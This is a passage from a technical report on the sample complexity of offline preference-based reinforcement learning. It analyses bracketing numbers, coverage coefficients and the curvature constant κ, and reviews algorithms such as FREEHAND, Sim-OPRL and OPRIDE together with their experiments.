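In a finite class, each reward can be its own bracket, with equal lower and upper functions, so 𝒩 can be set to the number of rewards. With δ = 0.05, log(𝒩/δ) is 16.8 for a million rewards and 23.7 for a billion. A class a thousand times larger therefore needs 41% more comparisons, other things equal.

*Linear rewards.* Let the reward be ⟨θ, φ(τ)⟩, where φ(τ) is a known list of d features of length at most R and θ is an unknown vector of length at most B. Zhan and colleagues prove that under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model the log bracketing number is at most of order d log(BR/η). The idea is to lay a grid over the possible θ. Moving θ by a distance s changes any trajectory's reward by at most Rs, and any reward difference by at most 2Rs. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so each preference probability changes by at most Rs/2. If every candidate θ is within s = η/(2R)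 of a grid point, its preference probabilities are within η/4 of that grid point's. Lowering and raising the grid point's probabilities by η/4 gives a bracket that contains the candidate.

A ball of radius B in d dimensions needs at most (1 + 2B/s)^d such grid points, which gives

log 𝒩(η) ≤ d log(1 + 4BR/η).

For d = 10 and BR = 10, this is 129 when N = 10,000 and 175 when N = 1,000,000. The required N appears on both sides of the sample-size formula, but this makes little difference because the right-hand side grows so slowly with N.

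Suppose there are 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and the reward is the sum of one table entry per step, each between 0 and 1. The table has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 entries. (At most 390 numbers matter, because adding a constant to all 40 entries for one step changes no comparison.) With N = 10,000, the same grid argument needs 100,000 values per entry, so the log bracketing number is at most 400 × ln(100,000), or about 4,600.

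If the reward can depend on the whole trajectory in any way, an unrestricted table needs an entry for each of the 40¹⁰ trajectories, or about 10¹⁶ numbers.

| Reward class | Free numbers | Bound on log 𝒩 at N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A million fixed candidates | none | 13.8 |
| Linear, 10 features, BR = 10 | 10 | 129 |
| Additive table | 400 | 4,600 |
| Unrestricted table, rewards from 0 to 10 | 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

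For the unrestricted table, the guarantee is useless at any realistic N, but learning can still be possible for some logs. The definition requires brackets that hold for all pairs of trajectories, while the proof uses them only on logged pairs. If the logging policies produce only three trajectories, brackets for those three are enough. However, C_r is then infinite for any target policy that produces other trajectories, so the guarantee is still useless for that policy.

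### Neural networks

The grid argument also works for a neural network with p parameters if the parameters are bounded and a small change in them has a limited effect on the output. The log bracketing number is then at most p times a logarithm. In a deep network, a small change can grow from layer to layer, so its effect on the output may be exponential in the depth, but the logarithm reduces this to a factor proportional to depth. The required number of comparisons therefore grows no faster than roughly the number of parameters times the depth.

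Parameter counting is a poor guide to how many comparisons a particular network needs. It counts parameter settings, whereas brackets count distinguishable reward functions, and many settings give the same function. A network with 10 inputs and one layer of 100 hidden units has 1,201 parameters. At 11.5 per parameter, as in the additive table, its bound is about 13,800. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the function, so each function is counted at least 100! times. Correcting for that lowers the bound by only log(100!), or about 364. To justify a much smaller bound, we would need a reason to think that the network's functions are alike in some other way, for example because training keeps its weights small. If p is larger than the number of labels, parameter counting gives no useful guarantee, but this isn't evidence that the network will fail.

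Counting functions has one clear advantage over measuring distances between parameters. Zhu and colleagues extend their linear analysis to rewards that are smooth but nonlinear in θ, but their bound on the error in θ then contains a term that does not shrink with more data. They leave open how to remove it. FREEHAND's guarantee has no such term because it concerns reward differences, so it is unaffected when two distant parameter vectors give the same rewards.

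The guarantee also assumes that the learner finds the maximum-likelihood reward, which is hard when the reward model is a neural network. If the optimiser stops g below the highest log-likelihood, the threshold for the confidence set drops by g. The true reward stays in the set, and the guarantee weakens as much as it would with a slack of ζ + g.

### A richer class also weakens coverage

C_r compares a reward's error on the target policy with its typical error on the log, taking the worst reward in the class. Adding rewards to the class can therefore raise C_r but cannot lower it. This effect has a simple formula in the earlier single-state example, where the log has twenty coin-flip actions and the target always takes action a.

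Write each action as +1 if it is a and −1 otherwise. An additive reward is then a weighted sum of twenty signs, plus a constant. A richer class might include interactions between steps, which are products of two or more signs. On the log, each term averages zero with variance one, and different terms are uncorrelated. On the target's trajectory, every term equals 1. With k terms, the worst error gives them all the same weight x. The errors add up to kx on the target but only to x√(2k) on a typical logged pair, so

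C_r = √(k/2).

| Reward class | Terms k | C_r² |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20 | 10 |
| Additive plus interactions between any two steps | 210 | 105 |
| Any function of the trajectory | 1,048,575 | 524,288 |

The log bracketing number is also roughly proportional to k, so the required number of comparisons grows like k². Allowing interactions between pairs of steps multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 110, and allowing every function multiplies it by about 2.7 billion.

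Adding a single reward to the class can make C_r infinite. Suppose the target policy sometimes produces a trajectory that the log never contains, and a class of a million rewards has a finite C_r. We add a reward that equals r⋆ except on that trajectory, where it is lower. The log bracketing number stays at 13.8, but C_r becomes infinite because no logged comparison can distinguish the new reward from r⋆.

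A smaller class needs fewer comparisons, but one that is too small may leave out the true reward, and then the theorem does not apply. The sample-size formula does not measure that risk. For example, an additive class would be a poor choice, however few comparisons it needs, if the judge marks a whole run down for one collision.

### Linear rewards in full

For linear rewards, the confidence set and the penalty of Zhu and colleagues have explicit formulas. Let xᵢ be the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison i, and let Σ be the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the n comparisons. This matrix records how much the log varies in each direction of feature space. Their confidence set is the ellipsoid of all θ with

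√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂)) ≤ w,

where θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and w is of order κ√((d + log(1/δ))/n). Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ in case the log does not vary at all in some direction.

The shape of the log-likelihood determines the width w. Near its maximum, the average log-likelihood has downward curvature of at least Σ/κ, because its second derivative is an average of xᵢxᵢᵀ weighted by the slope of the sigmoid. Randomness in the labels gives it a gradient of order √(d/n) at the true θ. The maximum is therefore at most order κ√(d/n) from the true θ, which is the gradient divided by the curvature.

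Let f be a policy's average feature vector and v a reference vector. The lowest relative value that any θ in the ellipsoid gives the policy is

⟨f − v, θ̂⟩ − w · √((f − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − v)).

So the inner minimisation, which FREEHAND must do by search, reduces here to subtracting a penalty. For the target policy, the square root is Zhan and colleagues' coverage coefficient C_lin, and the shortfall is at most 2w · C_lin.

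#### The four-action example

The example in which greedy optimisation fails shows the effect of the penalty. The four actions have features (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the true θ is (−1, 0.1). (A third coordinate, omitted here, is zero for every action and is there only so that the entries of θ sum to zero.) The features differ by (0, 1) in n − 1 comparisons and by (1, 0) in one, so Σ is diagonal with entries 1/n and (n − 1)/n.

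If n = 10,000 and the second action wins its only comparison with the third by luck, maximum likelihood makes the first coordinate of θ as large as the bound on θ's length allows, about 1.36, while the second coordinate stays near 0.10. The scores below use an illustrative width of w = 4/√n = 0.04 and the third action as the reference.

| Action | True reward | Fitted reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
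| 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | 4.00 | −2.54 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.36 | 4.00 | −2.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The greedy learner picks action 1 and loses 1.0 relative to the best action. The pessimistic learner picks action 4, the best one, even though that action never appears in the log. More comparisons of the first two actions leave their penalties at 4, because w shrinks like 1/√n while the square root grows like √n. The penalty for action 4 does shrink, and action 4 scores higher than action 3 once n exceeds about 1,600. With fewer comparisons, the pessimistic learner picks action 3 and loses 0.1.

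Zhu and colleagues also prove that no learner can do much better than the pessimistic one. For any Λ ≥ 2 and large enough n, every learner has a shortfall of order at least Λ√(d/n) on some problem with coverage coefficient at most Λ. This settles the dependence on coverage, dimension and sample size, but κ does not appear in the lower bound, so the two bounds match only if κ is treated as a constant.

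#### Recovering the linear bound

The general theorem gives nearly the same result. Let f be the target's average feature vector, v the reference's, and θ any candidate. The error in the target's relative value is ⟨f − v, θ⋆ − θ⟩, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most

√((f − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − v)) · √((θ⋆ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ⋆ − θ)).

The first factor is C_lin. The second is the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the logged pairs, which is the denominator of C_r when the average is taken over those pairs. Dividing by it shows that this version of C_r is at most C_lin. Since the logarithm of the bracketing number is of order d up to logarithmic factors, the required number of comparisons is of order C_lin² κ² d/ε², as in the linear theorem.

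The sample size for general function classes can also have a smaller constant than the linear one. Zhan and colleagues write the linear sample size with a factor of e^(4BR), where BR is the largest feature length times the largest parameter length. Theirs has a factor of e^(2r_max), where r_max bounds the rewards directly and is at most BR. If BR and r_max are both 5, the factors are about 485 million and 22,000. The gain comes from bounding the rewards directly, so a linear analysis with the same information about rewards could share it.

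### The curvature constant

For the sigmoid, one over the slope at a reward difference x is 2 + e^x + e^(−x). The slope is smallest at the largest possible difference, so κ grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

| Range of rewards | κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million |

When a trajectory's reward is the sum of per-step rewards of up to 1, its range equals the horizon. κ therefore grows exponentially with the horizon and is about 485 million at twenty steps. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and note that earlier online and offline analyses share it.

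The κ² dependence is partly an artefact of the proof. FREEHAND's analysis bounds the error in preference probabilities and then multiplies by κ to get the error in reward differences, which treats a nearly certain label as if it were as noisy as a coin flip. For the sigmoid, working directly with the Hellinger distance h, which the proof already controls, gives a better dependence on κ. The numbers √σ(x) and √(1 − σ(x)) are the coordinates of a point on a quarter circle. As x changes, the point moves along the circle at a speed of half the square root of the sigmoid's slope, which is at least 1/(2√κ). The average squared error in reward differences is therefore at most π²κh², compared with the bound of 2κ²h² obtained through probabilities. Since h² is of order log(𝒩/δ)/N for every reward in the confidence set, the same algorithm needs a number of comparisons proportional to κ, not κ². At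 a range of 10, the factor falls from 485 million to 22,000.

The remaining factor is unavoidable for some logs. Suppose trajectories A, B and C have rewards 10, 9 and 0, and the log compares A with C 1,000 times and B with C 1,000 times. A loses to C about once in 22,000 comparisons, and B about once in 8,100. In 84% of such logs, C never wins. These logs look the same whether A or B is better, so a learner can only guess. If the log compared A with B directly, A would win 73% of the time, and 100 comparisons would almost always be enough to tell which is better.

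So the number of comparisons needed depends on which trajectories the judge compared. The theorem uses the smallest slope anywhere in the range, even if every logged pair is close in reward and the relevant slope is near 1/4. A log of close comparisons can therefore be far more informative than the theorem implies.

### Attempts to remove the exponential

Two recent algorithms avoid most of this growth by choosing which comparisons to make. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the exponential growth to comparisons with a much weaker alternative, which almost any decent response wins. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in stages. Each stage compares new responses with those of a fixed opponent policy, and the policy learned in that stage becomes the next opponent. Even a poor opponent allows a constant improvement,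 so after about R_max stages, where R_max is the range of rewards, the opponent is good enough for comparisons to be informative. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features. Under this assumption, SE-POPO needs on the order of d · R_max⁷ · log(|ℛ|/δ)/ε² comparisons, where |ℛ| is the number of candidate rewards.

This is polynomial in the range, but the power is high. Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ is 10 million at a range of 10, which is below κ² but well above κ. It stays above κ until the range reaches about 21.

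*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) studies general reward classes in the bandit setting, which has no sequence of states. Its learner, GINOP, keeps a confidence set of the same kind as FREEHAND's and selects both options in a pair together, favouring pairs with high estimated rewards and an uncertain difference. The main term of its regret bound grows like the square root of the number of rounds, and κ multiplies only a lower-order term. As learning proceeds, both options come close to the best one, so the difference between their rewards falls where the sigmoid is steep.

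Neither method carries over to a fixed log, because the learner can't replace uninformative comparisons with closer ones. The example with A, B and C shows that no algorithm can avoid the exponential for every log. A guarantee could still depend on the reward gaps in the log, but offline results so far generally use the whole range. Ren and Xie's 2026 guarantee for preferences, for example, has constants that depend on the horizon through the range of possible comparisons.

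Offline learners can also need exponentially many comparisons because of poor coverage. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study learners that try to recover a target policy from comparisons of actions sampled by an initial policy. In their hard case, the initial policy almost never samples some actions that the target uses often. Every offline learner then needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to estimate the target's parameters to within ε. The coverage term C can be as large as e^R, where R bounds the distance between the two policies' parameters. A learner that collects new comparisons with each updated policy needs only about C · log(1/ε) comparisons, because each update improves the coverage of the next batch.

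Changing the objective can improve the dependence on ε. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) considers a learner that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Its offline guarantee needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε², if the log covers the optimal policy for this penalised objective. The faster rate does not carry over to maximising expected reward without the penalty.

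### Why online bounds need a different measure

A small log bracketing number does not guarantee that an online learner needs few trials. For example, a reward class over a million actions could contain one reward function per action, which gives 1 to that action and 0 to all the others. The log bracketing number of this class is at most 13.8, but an online learner may need to try hundreds of thousands of actions to find the rewarded one.

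The eluder dimension measures this difficulty. An item is independent of earlier items at scale α if two functions in the class nearly agree on the earlier items (the square root of their summed squared differences is at most α) but differ by at least α on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every item is independent of those before it, at a single scale of α or larger. Roughly, it is the number of times in a row that a learner that has fitted all the previous items can still be wrong about the next one. In the example, it is about a million.

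The offline bound does not need this measure because the log comes from a fixed distribution, and C_r accounts for the mismatch between that distribution and the target. The difficulty still appears in C_r, though. In the same example, C_r² is 250,000 if the log picks actions uniformly and the target is the rewarded action. An online learner's data distribution changes with each new policy, so its analysis must bound the surprises along every possible sequence.

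The regret bound of Chen and colleagues for general classes multiplies the square root of the number of episodes by a polynomial in the horizon and a complexity measure that combines eluder dimensions with log covering numbers. They measure regret in lost probability of winning rather than lost reward, so the analysis does not need to invert the link function. The link function's curvature still affects the bound through the eluder dimension. For preference probabilities linear in d features, this dimension is of order d up to logarithms. For a sigmoid of a linear function, their bound on the dimension has an extra factor equal to the squared ratio of the sigmoid's largest slope to its smallest, which is about 30 million at a reward range of 10.

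Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 lower bound by Bakhtiari and co-workers showing that the usual eluder dimension must grow with κ in models of this type. They replace this dimension with a version that accounts for the local slope of the sigmoid, which keeps κ out of the main term.

For problems with many steps, *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, ICML 2026) gives a general regret bound that grows like √T over T episodes. Its measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, reflects both the length of trajectories and the use of comparative feedback. When dynamics and rewards are linear in d features, this dimension is of order dH, and the regret is of order dH√T times the larger of H^(3/2) and κ. (The paper defines κ as the inverse of the constant used in this report.) When κ is the larger, reaching an average regret of ε per episode takes a number of episodes proportional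 to κ², so the exponential dependence remains.

The eluder dimension also appears in some methods that start from offline data. *OPRIDE* (2026) has a fixed dataset of trajectories but lets the learner choose which pairs to send to the judge, and its regret bound contains κ and the eluder dimension of differences in return. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the eluder dimension for online single-step problems with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In that paper's Bradley–Terry setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so κ is at most 5.1.

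## Unknown dynamics: a second confidence set for the transition model

FREEHAND scores a policy by averaging a candidate reward over the trajectories the policy would produce, which requires knowing the dynamics. A hospital learning a treatment policy from old records doesn't know them, because nobody can write down the probability that a given drug will stabilise a given patient. Zhan and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm, FREEHAND-transition, which estimates the dynamics from the same data and applies pessimism to both the dynamics and the reward.

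### The algorithm

The log already contains the necessary data. Each of its 2N trajectories shows, at every step before the last, a state, an action and the state that followed. For each step h the learner has a class of candidate transition models P_h, and it scores a candidate by the log-likelihood of the recorded next states:

L_h(P_h) = Σ log P_h(next state | state, action), summed over the 2N trajectories.

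Preference labels play no part in this sum. The algorithm then has three steps.

1. Form the confidence set R of rewards, exactly as FREEHAND does.
2. For each step h, find the transition model P̂_h with the highest L_h, and keep every P_h in the class with L_h(P_h) ≥ L_h(P̂_h) − ζ_P, where ζ_P is a second slack number. Do the same for the distribution of the initial state.
3. Return the history-dependent policy that maximises the smallest value of J(π; r, P) − E[r(τ)], with τ from μ_ref. The minimum runs over all rewards r in R and all dynamics P assembled from the models kept in step 2.

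The transition set leaves more uncertainty about rare actions, much as the reward set does about rare trajectories. Suppose a patient receives one treatment and either recovers or doesn't. The log contains treatment A 1,000 times, with 900 recoveries, and treatment B once, with a recovery. Maximum likelihood gives A a recovery probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 1. With a log-likelihood slack of 3, A's probability can fall only to about 0.875, while B's can fall to e⁻³, or about 0.05. If recovery is all that matters, the pessimistic learner picks A because its worst-case recovery probability is higher.

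The candidate dynamics affect only the first term of the objective in step 3, because the reference distribution is fixed. A constant added to the reward still cancels, because the probabilities in every candidate model sum to one. But FREEHAND's guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference now holds only up to the error in the dynamics, because even a policy that reproduces the reference can have a negative score under a pessimistic transition model.

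### Coverage of the dynamics

That error depends on whether a transition model can fit the log and still be wrong where the target policy goes. Let P⋆ be the true dynamics, and let ‖P_h − P⋆_h‖₁ be the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. It depends on the current state and action, and lies between 0 and 2. Zhan and colleagues define the transition coverage coefficient C_P as the largest value, over all steps h and all models P_h in the class, of

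The ratio is E[‖P_h − P⋆_h‖₁], with (s, a) drawn from π_tar at step h, divided by √E[‖P_h − P⋆_h‖₁²], with (s, a) drawn from the log at step h.

The log's state-action pairs here come in equal parts from μ₀ and μ₁, since both trajectories in a pair show how the environment behaves.

The argument that bounded C_r by the square root of trajectory coverage also works here, with single steps in place of trajectories. At least half of the log comes from μ₀, so C_P is at most √(2C_st), where C_st is step coverage against μ₀. (Zhan and colleagues state their bound with the density ratio itself, which is looser because the largest ratio is at least 1.)

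The two coefficients can differ widely. In the earlier twenty-step example, the target policy always takes action a, and the logged actions are fair coin flips. We can add a state, such as the weather, that changes randomly, without telling the learner that actions don't affect it. Step coverage is still 2, and the two trajectories in each logged comparison have the same distribution, so C_P is at most √2, about 1.4. If the reward class contains every function of the trajectory, C_r is still about 724.

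Step coverage can also be bad. If a state is reachable only by taking the right one of two actions twenty times in a row, a policy that picks actions uniformly at random reaches it about once in a million episodes. With data logged from that policy, a target policy that always reaches the state has step coverage of about a million, so the dynamics are as hard to cover as the trajectories.

### The guarantee

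Zhan and colleagues assume that the true transition model at every step is in its class, in addition to the assumptions of the earlier theorem. Let 𝒩_P be the largest bracketing number of any of the transition classes at precision 1/N. With slacks of order log(𝒩/δ) for the reward and log(H𝒩_P/δ) for the dynamics, their Theorem 4 gives, with high probability,

J(π_tar) − J(π̂) ≤ C_r · κ · √(c · log(𝒩/δ) / N) + H · r_max · C_P · √(c · log(H𝒩_P/δ) / N).

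The first term is the bound for known dynamics. The second is the additional error from estimating them, and it does not contain κ because the logged data contain the next states directly, rather than through a link function.

In the earlier table-based problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and rewards between 0 and 10, a transition model for one step has 40 × 10 = 400 probabilities. At N = 10,000, dividing the range of each into 100,000 intervals gives a log bracketing number of at most about 4,600, the same as for the additive reward table. The logarithms in the reward and dynamics terms are therefore about equal, so the comparison depends on the factors in front of them. The factor is H · r_max = 100 for the dynamics and κ = 22,000 for the reward, so the reward term is likely to dominate. With the sharper Hellinger argument, which replaces κ by a multiple of √κ ≈ 148, the two terms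 are of similar size when the coverage coefficients are similar.

### Replacing the dynamics one step at a time

The proof begins as before. The order of maximum and minimum removes the learned policy from the bound, which leaves only the error for the target policy. Let r and P be the reward and dynamics that are jointly least favourable to the target, and write D(π; r, P) for the objective in step 3. The remaining error splits into two parts:

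D(π_tar; r⋆, P⋆) − D(π_tar; r, P)
= [D(π_tar; r⋆, P⋆) − D(π_tar; r, P⋆)] + [J(π_tar; r, P⋆) − J(π_tar; r, P)].

The first bracket compares two rewards under the true dynamics, so the earlier theorem bounds it without change. The second compares the true and the candidate dynamics under one reward.

To bound the second bracket, Zhan and colleagues move from P to P⋆ through a chain of mixed models. An episode involves H random draws of a state, one for the initial state and H − 1 for the transitions. The k-th mixed model uses the true probabilities for the first k draws and the candidate's for the rest, so consecutive models differ in a single draw.

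Consider two neighbouring models that differ in the transition at step h. Up to that step both follow the true dynamics, so they produce the same histories with the same probabilities. After it, both follow the candidate. The only difference is how likely each next state is. From each next state, the episode continues to some expected total reward between 0 and r_max, so the values of the two models differ by at most

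r_max · E[‖P_h − P⋆_h‖₁], with (s, a) from π_tar at step h.

This average is at most C_P times the typical error on the logged data, by the definition of C_P. The likelihood argument bounds that error by order √(log(H𝒩_P/δ)/N). Summing over the H replacements gives the factor H · r_max.

For example, suppose a robot earns 10 if it gets through an episode without falling, and it never actually falls. A candidate model gives it a 1% chance of falling at each of 20 draws. The expected reward under the candidate is 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.18, so the total error is 1.82. Each replacement removes between 0.08 and 0.10 of this error. The norm is 0.02 at every draw, so the bound is 20 × 10 × 0.02 = 4. Nearly all of the excess arises because the proof bounds the change in expected reward at each draw by 0.2, although moving 1% of probability can change it by at most 0.1.

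The bound involves only single steps, even though the reward r in this argument may depend on the entire trajectory. This is because the error in a transition model depends only on the current state and action, so data from all histories that pass through the same state and action help to correct it. An error in a trajectory-wise reward, however, may affect only one complete trajectory. The reward may therefore need trajectory coverage, while the dynamics need only step coverage.

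This advantage depends on the recorded state containing everything that affects the next state. If a hospital's records omit a patient's earlier reaction to a drug, the next state depends on the patient's history as well as the current state and action. No model of the form P_h(· | s, a) can represent that dependence, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### The same idea with observed rewards

Pessimism over a set of transition models predates its use with preferences. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) studies a learner that knows the reward but must estimate the dynamics. Its algorithm, CPPO, maximises the worst-case value over a set of plausible models. If the model class is realizable and the log covers the target policy, CPPO provably competes with that policy, even if it is history-dependent. Many earlier guarantees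 for methods that estimate values directly required the log to cover every policy and the function class to satisfy Bellman completeness, which can fail when the class is enlarged. Uehara and Sun acknowledge that their own assumption, a realizable class of transition models, is usually considered stronger than realizability for value functions.

In one version of CPPO, the confidence set is a ball around the maximum-likelihood model, with distance measured in total variation (half the norm above). To decide whether a candidate belongs to the ball, the learner has to compare two complete distributions over next states, which is difficult when states are images or long lists of measurements. FREEHAND-transition uses only the probability that the candidate assigns to each observed next state. Zhan et al. prefer the likelihood for this reason, and note that Rigter et al. (2022) had already used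 it in a practical method. The choice has little effect on the theory because, with high probability, both sets contain the true model and only models close to it on the logged data.

Uehara and Sun also show that structure in the dynamics can relax the coverage requirement. If the state has several parts with separate transition rules, the log needs to cover each part together with the variables that influence it, but not every combination of parts. If ten independent parts each have a ratio of 2 between target and log, the ratio for the complete state is 1,024.

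Minimising over both the reward and transition models makes planning at least as hard as in FREEHAND. Practical methods usually replace this minimisation with penalties, as MCP does for the same two models.

### Asking about simulated trajectories

Estimating the dynamics doesn't require labels, so the learner can use any number of unlabelled trajectories for it and save the judge's time for the reward. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) studies this arrangement. The learner has a fixed, unlabelled log and no access to the environment, but it can ask a judge to compare trajectories of its choice. This relaxes the usual offline setting, in which the labels are fixed too.

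The simplest approach is to choose the pairs from the log. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) proposed this method, called OPRL, in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The learner shows the judge two recorded segments, fits a reward to the answers and then runs a standard offline algorithm. To find informative pairs, it can train several reward networks from different random starts and pick the pair on which they disagree most. If a fraction p of the networks predicts that the first segment wins, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is largest when the networks split evenly. In one of their experiments, the log contained runs of a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. The learner combined parts of these runs into a continuous counter-clockwise circuit that no recorded run contained.

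Sim-OPRL, the method of Pace and colleagues, generates the pairs in a learned model of the environment. It first fits the transition model and its confidence set to the log, then repeats the following steps until the label budget runs out.

1. For each reward that is still plausible, find the best policy under pessimistic dynamics. These policies are the candidates.
2. Among the candidates, choose the two policies whose trajectories have the most uncertain comparison.
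3. Simulate one trajectory from each policy in the learned model, ask the judge which is better, and update the set of plausible rewards.

At the end, Sim-OPRL returns the policy with the highest value after penalties for uncertainty about both the reward and the dynamics. It is optimistic about rewards when it chooses questions, because the judge's answers can reduce uncertainty about them, but it stays pessimistic about dynamics throughout because those answers don't show how the environment behaves.

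#### What the guarantees imply

Pace and colleagues prove a bound for each approach. Let N_o be the number of recorded transitions and N_p the number of labels. Both bounds contain the transition term from Theorem 4, with N_o under the square root. For pairs from the log, the reward term is of order κ · C_R · √(log(𝒩/δ)/N_p), where C_R is a version of the reward coverage coefficient. For simulated pairs, the reward term is the same without C_R, because the learner collects labels on trajectories from policies that could be optimal and so no longer depends on which trajectories are in the log.

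But the bound for simulated pairs cannot hold for every reward class. In the earlier example with one rewarded action among a million, there are no dynamics to learn. The number of questions needed to find the rewarded action grows in proportion to the number of actions, while the stated bound grows only with the logarithm of that number, so the bound fails when there are enough actions, whatever its constant. The proof seems to fail because it treats all the collected pairs as if they came from the policies that are most uncertain at the end, although the chosen policies change as labels arrive. A correct bound would need an additional factor such as the eluder dimension. That factor is modest for rewards that are linear in a few features.

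Extra labels do not reduce the transition term, which Pace and colleagues write as ε_T. To bring the shortfall down to ε, the learner needs on the order of 1/(ε − ε_T)² labels. That is four times as many as with perfect dynamics if ε_T is half of ε, and a hundred times as many if ε_T is 90% of ε. The shortfall can occasionally be smaller than ε_T, because errors in the reward and the dynamics can cancel, but this isn't guaranteed.

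#### The experiments of 2024

Pace and colleagues tested the methods in five simulated environments. Star MDP has five states and 40 logged trajectories. Gridworld has sixteen cells, and in FourRooms an agent looks for a goal in a small maze. HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot, with a million logged transitions from random behaviour. The last environment simulates patients with sepsis and has 1,440 states, three treatments that can each be on or off, and 10,000 logged episodes. The table shows how many labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over six runs. The last column covers an online method that could run policies in the real environment.

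| Environment | OPRL, most uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| FourRooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Choosing pairs from the log at random took 32 labels in Star MDP and between 92 and 108 in the next three environments.

Sim-OPRL, which uses simulated pairs, needed the fewest labels of the offline methods in every environment, but in three of the five it needed only about a quarter to a third fewer than OPRL. The saving was largest in Star MDP because every logged trajectory there passes through the state with a negative reward. The state's effect therefore largely cancels when logged trajectories are compared, and the labels provide little information about how bad it is. A simulated trajectory can avoid that state. In HalfCheetah with random data and a budget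 of 30 labels, Sim-OPRL reached a return of 49 and OPRL 47, a difference well within the experiment's error.

Sim-OPRL needed fewer labels when the logged data was better, as the theory predicts. For HalfCheetah, it needed 50 labels with random data, 36 with data from a mediocre policy and 30 with data that included expert behaviour. In Star MDP, returns fell when Pace and colleagues removed pessimism about the dynamics from either the final policy or the simulated trajectories. However, these experiments tested an approximation of the theory, because the researchers used ensembles of five networks as the confidence sets and set the size of the penalties by hand.

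### Choosing better pairs from the log

Simulation is not the only way to make questions more relevant to the policy. *OPRIDE* describes a method that keeps to recorded trajectories but chooses between them differently. It trains several reward functions on resampled labels and computes a value function V_i for each. It then asks about the pair of trajectories that maximises

|(V_i(τ₁) − V_j(τ₁)) − (V_i(τ₂) − V_j(τ₂))|.

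If one value function gives two trajectories 8 and 3 while another gives them 4 and 5, the result is |(8 − 3) − (4 − 5)| = 6. If the other gives them 4 and −1, the result is 0, because both functions give the same difference between the trajectories. OPRL's measure counts only how many networks predict each winner, so an equal split gets the highest score even if every network predicts a negligible gap.

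With ten labels per task, OPRIDE reached an average score of 65 on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 30 for OPRL. Part of the gain came from a second change, which makes the learner discount future rewards more heavily where its value estimates vary most. An ablation on seven tasks kept that change fixed and varied only the choice of pairs. The average scores were about 58 for random pairs, 57 for the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, and 83 for the pairs OPRIDE chose. Choosing pairs by disagreement therefore did not help here, although it saved labels in most of the environments of Pace and colleagues. The difference may be due to OPRIDE's experiments using far fewer labels, because networks trained on a few labels may disagree for reasons unrelated to the task.

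Good scores don't always show that the learner learned anything from the labels. Shin and colleagues replaced the rewards in many standard offline datasets with zeros or a constant and found that the learned policies often did as well as with the true rewards. *OPRIDE* includes a similar check. On an object-pushing task, a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5 and OPRIDE scored 59.1, so the labels contributed almost nothing. On a sweeping task, zero reward scored 29 and OPRIDE scored 78.5, which is much better evidence that its choice of pairs helps.

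The theorem in *OPRIDE* also has separate error terms for the limited log and the limited number of labels, and the label term includes the eluder dimension. But the theorem applies to a learner that samples new trajectories from two selected policies, whereas the tested method picks from recorded trajectories.

### Can people judge trajectories that never happened?

Sim-OPRL assumes that the judge applies the same reward and link function to simulated trajectories as to real ones. The experiments did not test this, because the labels came from each environment's true reward function, which returns a number for any sequence of states and actions, even an impossible one. If a simulated patient's blood pressure recovered in a way that no treatment could cause, a doctor might reject the case, judge its realism instead of its outcome, or guess.

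Such cases may not be rare. If a learned model has a 1% chance of producing an impossible transition at each of 20 steps, 18% of its trajectories and 33% of the trajectory pairs given to the judge contain at least one. Pessimism about the dynamics should make impossible transitions less frequent by keeping the simulated policies near well-recorded states and actions, but it can't eliminate them.

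Pace and colleagues see an advantage in using synthetic cases when privacy rules restrict access to real records, since experts could give their opinions without seeing any patient's data. Shin and colleagues had earlier chosen recorded segments instead, because a simulated query is useful only if the simulator is accurate enough for a person to judge what it shows. An inaccurate transition model can therefore harm both Sim-OPRL's planning and the labels it collects, but the published bound accounts only for the harm to planning.

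## When covering each step is enough, and when whole trajectories must be covered

FREEHAND-transition needs only step coverage to learn the dynamics, but its reward error depends on C_r, which can be as large as the square root of trajectory coverage. This dependence is unsurprising when the reward can depend on the whole trajectory. It is less obvious for additive rewards, where each step's reward depends only on the state and action. A log that covers every state-action pair might then seem sufficient, even if it never contains a complete trajectory of the target policy.

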